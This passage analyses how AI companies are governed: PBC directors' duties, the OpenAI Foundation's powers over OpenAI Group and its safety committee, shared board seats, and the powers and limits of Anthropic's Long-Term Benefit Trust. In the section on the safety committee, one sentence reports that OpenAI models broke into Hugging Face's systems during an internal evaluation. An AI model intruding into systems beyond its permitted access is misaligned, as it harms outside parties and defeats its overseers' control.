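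Cook relied on the protection in section 365(b). The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. To show that it was uninformed, they needed to allege facts suggesting that it had failed to inform itself about all three interests, but their complaint covered only the price. Cook interpreted the "sound judgment" condition as a test for waste, meaning a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing, but MPower had received a loan it needed.

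After this ruling, a PBC with the two offers above could probably accept the $50 billion offer if its directors had considered what each sale would mean for stockholders, the people affected and the named benefit.

### Nonprofits

Directors of a nonprofit serve its charitable purpose and have no stockholders' interests to weigh against it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed before its restructuring, describes this duty for the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors must act with loyalty and care and "in support and furtherance of the Mission". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

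The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. Because the public cannot sue to enforce those duties, the state acts on its behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

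Directors whose only purpose is to benefit humanity still have a lot to decide. One director might want to delay a model because it could help people build weapons. Another might want to launch it quickly because it could help find new medicines, or because a less careful rival would otherwise set the industry's standards. Both would be trying to serve that purpose, but neither could properly vote for a launch in order to raise an investor's return.

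### OpenAI Group's rule for safety decisions

OpenAI Group is a PBC, so by default its directors would balance the mission against stockholders' returns. While OpenAI was planning its restructuring, Not For Private Gain warned that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter gives them one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then secured such a duty, but only on safety and security issues. On those issues, the agreement with California requires a charter clause under which the board must "consider only the Mission" and disregard stockholders' financial interests.

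The clause covers decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, and decisions by OpenAI Group's board on the same subjects. The board applies ordinary PBC balancing to everything else. The Not For Private Gain coalition called the clause a critical requirement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but regretted that it does not explicitly cover other decisions where profit might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

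The boundary between the two kinds of decision is unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Delaying a launch for more tests would surely qualify. It is harder to say whether the clause covers the share of computing power that safety researchers receive, or a launch date that executives promise to customers before the tests begin. If the board treats the date as a commercial matter, it can balance the mission against profit when setting the schedule, and the safety decision then comes late and under pressure.

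A stockholder could also argue that the clause conflicts with section 365(a), which requires every PBC's board to balance three interests and contains no exception for a charter that requires directors to ignore two of them. California's agreement describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a charter modify the board's authority over the business. OpenAI could reply that the law sets no minimum weight for stockholders' interests, so a charter can reduce that weight to zero for some decisions. *Drakes Landing* did not settle this point because the case didn't involve such a clause.

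### A three-month delay under each standard

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and three more months of testing would cost it $2 billion in revenue. The testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost outsiders $400 billion and the developer $40 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

| Average effect of the delay | Stockholders | Outsiders | Total |
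|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | –$2bn | $0 | –$2bn |
| Lower risk of an accident | +$0.4bn | +$4bn | +$4.4bn |
| Net effect | –$1.6bn | +$4bn | +$2.4bn |

These figures count all the lost revenue as profit and exclude what customers lose by waiting. On these assumptions, the delay benefits society but hurts stockholders.

| Standard | The board may | The board must | The board must be able to show |
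|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Launch, or delay for a business reason | Aim at long-term stockholder value | An informed, disinterested decision with a rational link to that value |
| PBC | Launch or delay, even at a net cost to stockholders | Balance all three interests | That it informed itself about each of them |
| Nonprofit | Launch or delay, whichever it believes serves its purpose | Put the purpose ahead of private profit | How the decision advances the purpose |
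| OpenAI Group, on safety | Launch or delay, whichever it believes serves the mission | Disregard stockholders' financial interests | Reasons based only on the mission |

An ordinary board would invite legal trouble if it recorded that the delay would cost stockholders $1.6 billion and that it was delaying purely for the public's sake, because that would be close to the policy Chandler rejected. But the $40 billion figure for the company's loss from an accident is a guess. If an accident would cost the company $200 billion, cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $2 billion to stockholders, and the delay would pay for itself. For a company worth $2 trillion, a $200 billion loss is a 10% fall in value, which is plausible if governments restricted its models after the accident.

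An ordinary board that wants to delay a launch can therefore often find an honest business reason, but it could just as easily rely on the $40 billion estimate to justify launching. A court would probably defer to either decision.

A PBC's board could accept the $40 billion estimate, admit that stockholders would lose, and delay anyway. It could also launch, if it gave enough weight to the $1.6 billion. But it shouldn't launch without asking about the risk to outsiders. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. Under section 366 of the Delaware Code, a PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those affected. The report must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about its success. It doesn't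 have to be public unless the charter or bylaws require it.

The $2 billion matters to a nonprofit only as a means to its charitable purpose. If the directors reasonably believed the money would fund research that prevented more harm than the tests would, they could launch. They would need to be able to explain that reasoning to an attorney general.

OpenAI Group's directors could not count the $1.6 billion as a loss to stockholders. If they accepted the other figures, they would have to delay, unless they thought three extra months with the model would benefit humanity by more than $4 billion.

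The clause excludes stockholders' financial interests, but it doesn't expressly stop a director from arguing that OpenAI needs the $2 billion to stay ahead of a less careful rival, and that staying ahead serves the mission. OpenAI Group's directors can perhaps protect revenue if they believe it will eventually benefit humanity, much as ordinary directors can help outsiders if they believe stockholders will eventually benefit. A director determined to launch could use this argument to consider much of what the clause was meant to exclude.

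The directors' other roles make this more likely. The same people may have to balance stockholders' returns against the mission at their next meeting, when they set prices or approve a budget. Most of them also sit on the Foundation's board, where they owe no duty to stockholders. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep these duties separate.

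### Are ordinary directors forced to maximise profit?

Supporters of unusual structures for AI companies sometimes argue that the law forces ordinary directors to put profit before safety. The craigslist ruling seems to support this argument, because Chandler wrote that directors must promote the company's value for its stockholders.

Scholars disagree about how binding this duty is. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, takes it seriously. In a 2012 article that Open Casebook quotes, he accepted that companies may give to charity or pay higher wages than they need to, but only because their directors justify the expense as increasing long-run profit. Chandler cited Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor with a similar view, for the point that a decision needs only a plausible connection to a business purpose that ultimately benefits stockholders, and that other groups cannot gain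 at stockholders' expense.

Macey was responding to Lynn Stout, another law professor, who argued in 2008 that corporate law imposes no real duty to maximise profit. Her main evidence was that courts almost never enforce one, because the business judgment rule protects nearly every decision directors make.

The two sides would probably agree about most safety decisions. Strine and Macey would let an ordinary board delay the model if it expected the tests to protect the company's reputation, and Stout would let it delay even if it didn't. They would disagree if the directors admitted that stockholders would be worse off. Few boards have reason to admit this, particularly when nobody knows what an accident would cost.

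The law generally doesn't require directors to maximise profit when they decide whether to launch a product, though it largely does when they sell the company for cash. Their fiduciary duty usually doesn't require them to skip safety tests. Directors who do so are more likely to be responding to competitors, to the stockholders who elect them, or to the value of their own shares.

### Does PBC status change anything?

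PBC status might seem to add little to the freedom that ordinary directors already have. Either kind of board could launch the model in the example or find a lawful way to delay it. In a 2014 article that Greco and Guarnera cite, Strine wrote that the business judgment rule would protect a PBC board's good-faith balancing. Section 365(b) gives PBC directors much the same protection that ordinary directors already had.

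*Drakes Landing* also supports this sceptical view. Cook wrote that, even without the PBC statute, he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the committee under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law. That section, amended in 2025, protects certain deals that disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. It also applies to ordinary corporations, so one that used the same kind of committee might well have won the same case.

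Simmerman and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, consider the ruling significant because it confirms that directors' duties serve a different purpose in a PBC. The difference matters most when directors cannot, or would rather not, claim that helping the public will also enrich stockholders. A PBC's board can accept the lower of two cash offers to protect a safety team. It can also tell investors that a delay will cost them money, without having to invent a business reason for it.

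The Craigslist case shows both the value and the limits of this freedom. If Craigslist had been a PBC whose charter named free community listings as its public benefit, Newmark and Buckmaster could have defended its culture as a goal in itself, and Chandler's main legal objection would no longer have applied. But they might still have lost, because he found that their real motive was to punish eBay, and PBC status would not have made that motive disinterested.

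PBC status helps directors who already want to protect the public, but does little to make other directors do so. It can also help people with no interest in the public benefit. At MPower, it protected directors who had handed control to two lenders, and the court did not have to decide whether the deal was good for students. Directors decide how to balance shareholders' interests against the public's, so the result depends heavily on who can appoint and remove them.

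## OpenAI: a nonprofit that appoints the company's board

At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation chooses every director of OpenAI Group, although Microsoft, other investors and employees own about three-quarters of the shares. But in September 2026, nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's own board also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so they largely oversee themselves.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, added a company that limited investors' profits in 2019, and replaced that company with OpenAI Group on 28 October 2025.

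### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware corporation without stock, under its *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation* (2015). Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, rather than advancing "the private gain of any person".

A corporation without stock cannot sell shares to pay for computing power, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit's board still managed the whole business, and the subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that governs a limited liability company, put the mission ahead of profit.

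Investors in the subsidiary could earn a profit only up to a cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, OpenAI set the cap at 100 times their investment. If one of them invested $10 million and its stake would have been worth $5 billion without the cap, it would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

The cap didn't reduce this investor's return until its stake had grown a hundredfold, so it did little to restrain the usual desire for growth. It would have mattered if OpenAI had built AGI and earned larger profits than any company before it. Most of those profits would then have gone to a charity, and the early investors would have had no financial reason to push for more.

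The old structure also reserved control of AGI for the nonprofit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could decide that nobody should sell it. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the 2025 restructuring ended that exclusion. The nonprofit now has no authority over AGI beyond its general powers over safety and the board.

### From a cap to ordinary stock

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a much bigger change, in which a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business and the nonprofit would become a minority stockholder that funded work in health care, education and science. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. In a letter of 15 May to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys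 general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the change.

OpenAI still planned to remove the cap. It argued that a capped structure made sense when one AGI developer seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition should make hundredfold returns rarer, but that is not a strong reason to remove the cap, because a cap that investors never reach costs them nothing. Investors who wanted it gone presumably thought they might reach it, or disliked holding a claim that was hard to value and sell. Each round of investors could have a different cap, while public markets are used to shares that all earn the same return.

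OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, so the investor in the example would now keep the whole $5 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on profits above the cap and received 26% of OpenAI Group in ordinary equity. Its share of the company's value is therefore the same whether OpenAI does fairly well or extraordinarily well.

OpenAI has never disclosed the full terms of the caps, so outsiders can't calculate what the nonprofit gave up. To see what the answer depends on, suppose the caps limited everyone except the nonprofit to $1 trillion in total (an invented figure), and the nonprofit also owned 2% of the company, the stake that news reports gave in 2023.

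| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $10bn | $130bn |
| $1tn | $20bn | $260bn |
| $2tn | $1tn | $520bn |
| $10tn | $9tn | $2.6tn, plus the warrant |

On these figures, the nonprofit is better off with ordinary stock if the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Assuming the warrant is worth nothing and the company ends up worth either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, the exchange favours the nonprofit only if the chance of $10 trillion is below about 4%.

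People who expect AGI to be enormously profitable therefore tend to think the nonprofit sold too cheaply. One of them, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In January 2025, when OpenAI still planned to separate the nonprofit from the business, news reports put the nonprofit's prospective stake at only about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated would have been between 9% and 19% of the company.

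According to OpenAI, its directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California relied partly on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view when it decided not to object. These checks make a plain giveaway unlikely, but any valuation still depends on the probability assigned to the outcomes in the last row of the table, and advisers can reasonably disagree about that probability by a factor of ten.

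### The warrant and the current stakes

The warrant gives the Foundation back some of the gains if OpenAI Group is extraordinarily successful. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so the threshold, a tenfold rise in its share price, would imply a value of about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime. The Foundation receives more shares the further the price is above that threshold when the warrant expires after 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't published how many.

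Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed over caution, and that this might bias its safety committee. As OpenAI describes the warrant, its payoff depends on the price at expiry, which somewhat weakens the point about speed. If the price rose twentyfold by 2032 and then collapsed, the Foundation would earn nothing from the warrant, while a slower rise that lasted until 2040 would pay in full. But the warrant does reward risk. It is worth nothing if the company ends up at $4 trillion, so a Foundation that cared only about its endowment would sometimes prefer a gamble between $1 trillion and $7 trillion to a certain $4 trillion.

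The Foundation's percentage has since fallen because OpenAI has sold new shares. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if all that money was spent on new shares. The table applies the same calculation to the other holders and assumes that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any of the new shares.

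| Holder | At closing, October 2025 | Estimate after the March 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 54.6% |

The Foundation's smaller stake was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion at closing. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, presented the link between the company's success and the charity's budget as a strength. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for its philanthropy, which began with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

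OpenAI describes everyone's shares as the same type of traditional stock, but its charter allows for different types. The charter authorises about 17.9 billion shares of common stock and 5.5 billion of preferred stock in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a post on the website of a firm that files incorporation papers. OpenAI may not have issued all of these shares. But if some investors hold preferred stock with a liquidation preference, they would be paid before the Foundation in a low-priced sale.

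### How the Foundation appoints and removes directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a separate class of shares, Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. As long as it keeps that stock, its board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors. New funding rounds can shrink the Foundation's 22% stake without affecting this right.

The Foundation's board can also remove a director by its own vote at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, the charter lets stockholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

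A two-thirds vote at OpenAI would be hard to reach without the Foundation. If each share carried one vote and the March estimates were right, the other shareholders would need about 86% of the remaining votes. They couldn't reach two-thirds without Microsoft, and even with Microsoft they would need about 80% of the votes held by employees and other investors.

In September 2026 OpenAI Group had nine directors, so investors could remove at most three in one year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could remove a director they thought cared too much about the mission, but the Foundation might appoint another with the same opinions. Even so, *Not For Private Gain* argues that any power of other stockholders to remove directors weakens the nonprofit's control.

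The agreement with the California Attorney General also lists six decisions that OpenAI Group cannot take without the Foundation's written approval:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the mission in its charter
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that votes in elections of directors, apart from some issues of Class B common stock
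- changing the charter or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the holder of Class N stock

The Foundation's veto rights work like a venture investor's protective provisions, but they don't include the usual veto over new shares that rank equal to or ahead of the holder's own. They protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors much better than its financial stake. They also don't cover budgets, product launches or large computing contracts, so the Foundation has to influence most of the business through the directors it chooses.

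The Foundation can give up its Class N stock if its own board decides to. It would then lose its power to appoint the company's directors and its six vetoes. A future Foundation board might consider this if investors in a stock market listing objected to having no say over the company's board.

### Dismissing the chief executive

The Foundation has to work through OpenAI Group's board to replace the chief executive, and the bylaws have made this harder. In November 2023, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman. Since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive has required two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. The article cites an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit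 against OpenAI.

With eight non-employee directors, as in September 2026, a dismissal would take six votes, so any three of them could block it. The Foundation could probably overcome a block by replacing one of the three. Suppose five of the eight wanted to dismiss Altman and three refused. If the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board sided with the five, they would together have seven of that board's eleven votes. Assuming that the Foundation decides by simple majority, they could replace one of the three opponents on OpenAI Group's board with someone who would cast the sixth vote.

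That takes more steps and time than it did in 2023, and Altman's supporters could use the delay to organise. The rule also has a legitimate purpose, which is to stop a bare majority from making a hasty decision it later regrets. Under it, the nonprofit needs broader agreement to replace the chief executive than to replace the directors who oversee him.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's most direct power over the business belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year as an advisory body with 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was one of its first members but has since left. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later and now chairs it.

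The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release. It can do this even when a model's measured risks are low enough for OpenAI's own rules to permit release. It could therefore stop a release solely because its members didn't trust the tests.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, while OpenAI Group builds and sells the models. The agreement with California therefore requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders know the committee's strongest power but not every decision that must go to it.

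It is unclear whether the committee can stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally. The agreements describe its powers as going "up to and including" a halt to a release, which might be their limit. But they also give it oversight of model development, and pausing a dangerous training run would be an obvious safety measure. This matters because a model can cause harm before anyone decides to sell it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal evaluation.

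Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed releases on many other occasions. He also said nobody at OpenAI had resisted. As Not For Private Gain noted, he gave few details of when or why, so the delays might have been minor.

Under the agreements, the committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI Group's, but may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings. He receives everything the company's directors normally receive, plus any additional information they get about safety. The other members can serve on both boards, as Adam D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone do. According to OpenAI, both were already on the committee when Kolter joined it.

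In September 2026 the committee gained a second member from outside the company's board, Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

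Its members are all part-time directors who depend on the company's staff for most of their information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation employed anyone to help with oversight. But OpenAI Group must provide staff, research and access to its models free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

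### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general secured 20 commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting to the restructuring. The most important preserve the Foundation's power over the board, the committee's power over releases, and the rule that directors consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. Others let the attorneys general monitor OpenAI.

California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, or a charter amendment that weakens the Class N stock. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction and charge their reasonable cost to the Foundation.

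OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, and give Delaware advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Senior people from the company must be available to meet with California officials every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year.

If the Foundation decided to surrender control, the attorneys general would have no vote, but they would have three weeks' notice to persuade it otherwise or go to court. That notice is valuable because a court can stop a transaction far more easily than it can reverse one after the shares have changed hands.

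OpenAI Group must report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission, whereas an ordinary PBC can report only to its stockholders. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees. But its own board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgment.

OpenAI also promises in its "OpenAI Charter" to stop competing with another AGI project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. An ordinary company would not make this promise to a rival. The Charter is a public statement of principles, not the company's legal charter. OpenAI Group has to use these principles to carry out its mission, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in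 the certificate of incorporation.

### The same people on both boards

These powers depend on Foundation directors being willing to use them against the company. At the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also joined OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, described them as bringing Wall Street pedigree before a possible listing in 2027.

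This problem hardly existed before 2025, because the nonprofit's board ran the business itself and had a duty only to the mission. The restructuring created a second board, which also has a duty to stockholders, and filled it with members of the nonprofit's board. If OpenAI Group's board neglects the mission, the Foundation's remedy is to remove the directors responsible, but nine of the eleven people who would vote on their removal sit on OpenAI Group's board themselves.

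Not For Private Gain also argues that if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company, their control of appointments does little for the public and mostly protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Protection from a takeover gave OpenAI's managers a reason to want this structure even if they never expected the Foundation to overrule them. The report doesn't prove what the directors wanted, though, and a defence against takeovers could also protect the mission.

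The directors' other jobs add to the concern. Before Christiano's appointment, six of the ten Foundation directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. These ties vary widely in strength. Nubank and BNY are customers, and a bank would lose little if OpenAI delayed a model by three months. But a delay could affect the products of Taylor's company, Sierra, which builds its chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, which is a major customer through its Poe service. Altman has invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it.

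The agreements allow directors to serve on both boards, but they require at least two Foundation directors, Kolter and one other, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Directors who serve on both must receive annual training on which duty applies when, provided by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers.

Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, meets Delaware's version of the rule, which requires only two directors. California's version is less clear, because it refers to a "current" director of the nonprofit who will serve only on its board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, one of the original directors should have left OpenAI Group's board, and none had when Christiano joined. OpenAI's description of the plan, in which a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, supports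 this stricter reading.

The stricter reading would have produced almost the same overlap. If an existing director had stepped down from OpenAI Group's board and Christiano had not joined, eight of the Foundation's ten directors would have served on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now. Adding a director with expertise in AI safety probably serves the requirement's purpose better than having a long-standing director give up one of two seats. Not For Private Gain had itself asked for a new director with this expertise in November 2025.

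OpenAI says the boards share directors to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Parent companies usually put their own people on their subsidiaries' boards, and a separate Foundation board that met a few times a year could easily become ignorant of the business or permanently hostile to it. Directors who set OpenAI Group's budget also know where a safety problem might begin.

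Parent companies often own the whole subsidiary, so their directors have no other stockholders to satisfy, but outside owners hold more than three-quarters of OpenAI Group's shares. The Foundation also doesn't need shared directors to stay informed. Kolter, who can halt a release, already attends the company's board meetings and receives its papers without having a vote. If that is enough for him, it would probably be enough for most of the Foundation's other directors.

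The OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors, so removing someone from OpenAI Group's board takes six votes if all of them vote. Nine of the eleven also sit on the Group's board, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would have to persuade four of those nine.

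## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees don't sit on the board. A trustee who votes to remove a director is therefore never voting on their own seat, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would be. The Trust has fewer powers than the Foundation, which appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors. The Trust has no known veto over Anthropic's business decisions, and the company's stockholders have had a way to overrule it since it began.

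### What the trust owns and who runs it

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would begin electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It then replaced the committee with a trust and created Class T stock for the trust.

Class T stock now carries no financial claim. It originally carried a very small one, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. Morley is a Yale law professor, the other two are corporate lawyers, and all three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel. The trust owned 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one, as loops reports.

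A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue neglectful trustees, so Delaware law lets its founding document name someone else to enforce it. Anthropic's trust agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. These parties have the most to lose from extra caution, and the agreement names no one else to sue the trustees if they neglect safety.

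Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, but the trustees make the final choice. The short terms make the trustees reassess each other every year without letting the company drop one it dislikes.

The first trustees were:

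- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the global health charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US

Only Christiano led an organisation devoted to AI safety, and he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Shah chaired the trust when Anthropic filed to go public, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, 2026), published by The Standard. Ben Bernanke had joined in July. The prospectus provides for five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

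In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees may not need much technical knowledge to find capable directors, but they need more when considering whether to replace them, because they would have to judge whether the directors are making sound decisions about a dangerous model.

Trustees hold no equity, but neither Anthropic's announcement of the trust nor the designers' account includes their pay. A large fee could make a trustee reluctant to upset the company, even though the company cannot end a trustee's term on its own.

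### Notice and advice without a veto

Class T stock comes with what Anthropic calls "protective provisions". In a venture investor's contract, that phrase means a veto, but here it means that Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trustees can then ask their directors to oppose the plan, or replace those directors if there is enough time.

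Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or when the expense would be clearly unreasonable and far exceed the benefit to the trust. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board settles any dispute about what is reasonable. Morley and colleagues mention no equivalent rule at Anthropic.

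The trustees also advise the company, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy.

If the trustees concluded that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not halt the release themselves, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. They would have to persuade their four directors to order a delay, or replace any who refused. They would have to act through the directors in the same way to dismiss the chief executive.

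Any new directors would owe the usual duties of a public benefit corporation's board, so they could not simply follow the trustees' instructions. This process would probably take too long if the launch were only days away.

Anthropic intended the trust to address questions that develop slowly. Its example was ensuring that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against attacks by foreign states, rather than prioritizing being first over all other goals. Trustees can influence such priorities over several years by choosing directors who share their concerns.

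### The schedule and what happened

Morley and colleagues describe a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Its charter let the trust elect three of the five directors from November 2024, earlier than it had promised.

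Anthropic said it chose this gradual approach because it wanted time to correct an experimental design and because young companies often work best with few people to satisfy. As a company matures and affects society more, it has a greater need for checks on its power.

On 14 April 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees four of the board's seven seats. Infobae's *Los fundadores de Anthropic piden quedarse con el 50% del voto* (2026) notes that this was the trust's first majority. It came within the four years Anthropic had promised, but about 17 months after the charter first allowed it.

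The delay may have mattered less than it seems, since the company's leaders knew the trust could fill its remaining seats. But if an emergency had arisen in 2025, the trustees would have had to find and appoint another director before they could rely on a majority.

The trust's majority on the board lasted only weeks. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops described the board.

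| Director | Position | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President; chairs the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred holders' director | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Trust |
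| Vacant since May | | Trust |

Anthropic didn't announce who appointed Liddell, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust did. Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, according to Reuters.

With one seat empty, the trust's directors had three votes out of six, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, breaks ties. He could therefore have won a vote against all three with the support of his sister and the preferred holders' director. He could not have broken a tie where he had a conflict of interest, presumably including a vote on his own dismissal. The prospectus allows for such a gap, because Anthropic promises in it that the trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a number that includes vacancies.

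Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the preferred holders' director, according to loops. The trust's planned majority was three directors out of five, or 60%, so even a full set of its appointees might have been unable to make those decisions alone. An unpublished agreement listed the decisions this rule covered. The charter of September 2026 no longer contained the rule, though loops suspects that the investors' private agreement still gave their director some special powers.

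The trust may also not be free to choose its directors. The same charter refers to a "Voting Agreement" that the trust appears to have joined. Anthropic hadn't published this agreement by early October, and loops says it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Mowshowitz calls one of the trust's seats in the later prospectus "trickier" than the others. If the trust needed someone else's agreement to fill even one of its four seats, it would control only three of the board's seven seats.

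### How stockholders could overrule the trust

Trustees choose their successors, so stockholders cannot vote them out at an annual meeting. Anthropic therefore included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees could also agree on a change with either the stockholders or the company's directors. The option of agreeing with the directors ended when the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees could then choose directors who would agree to give the trust more power.

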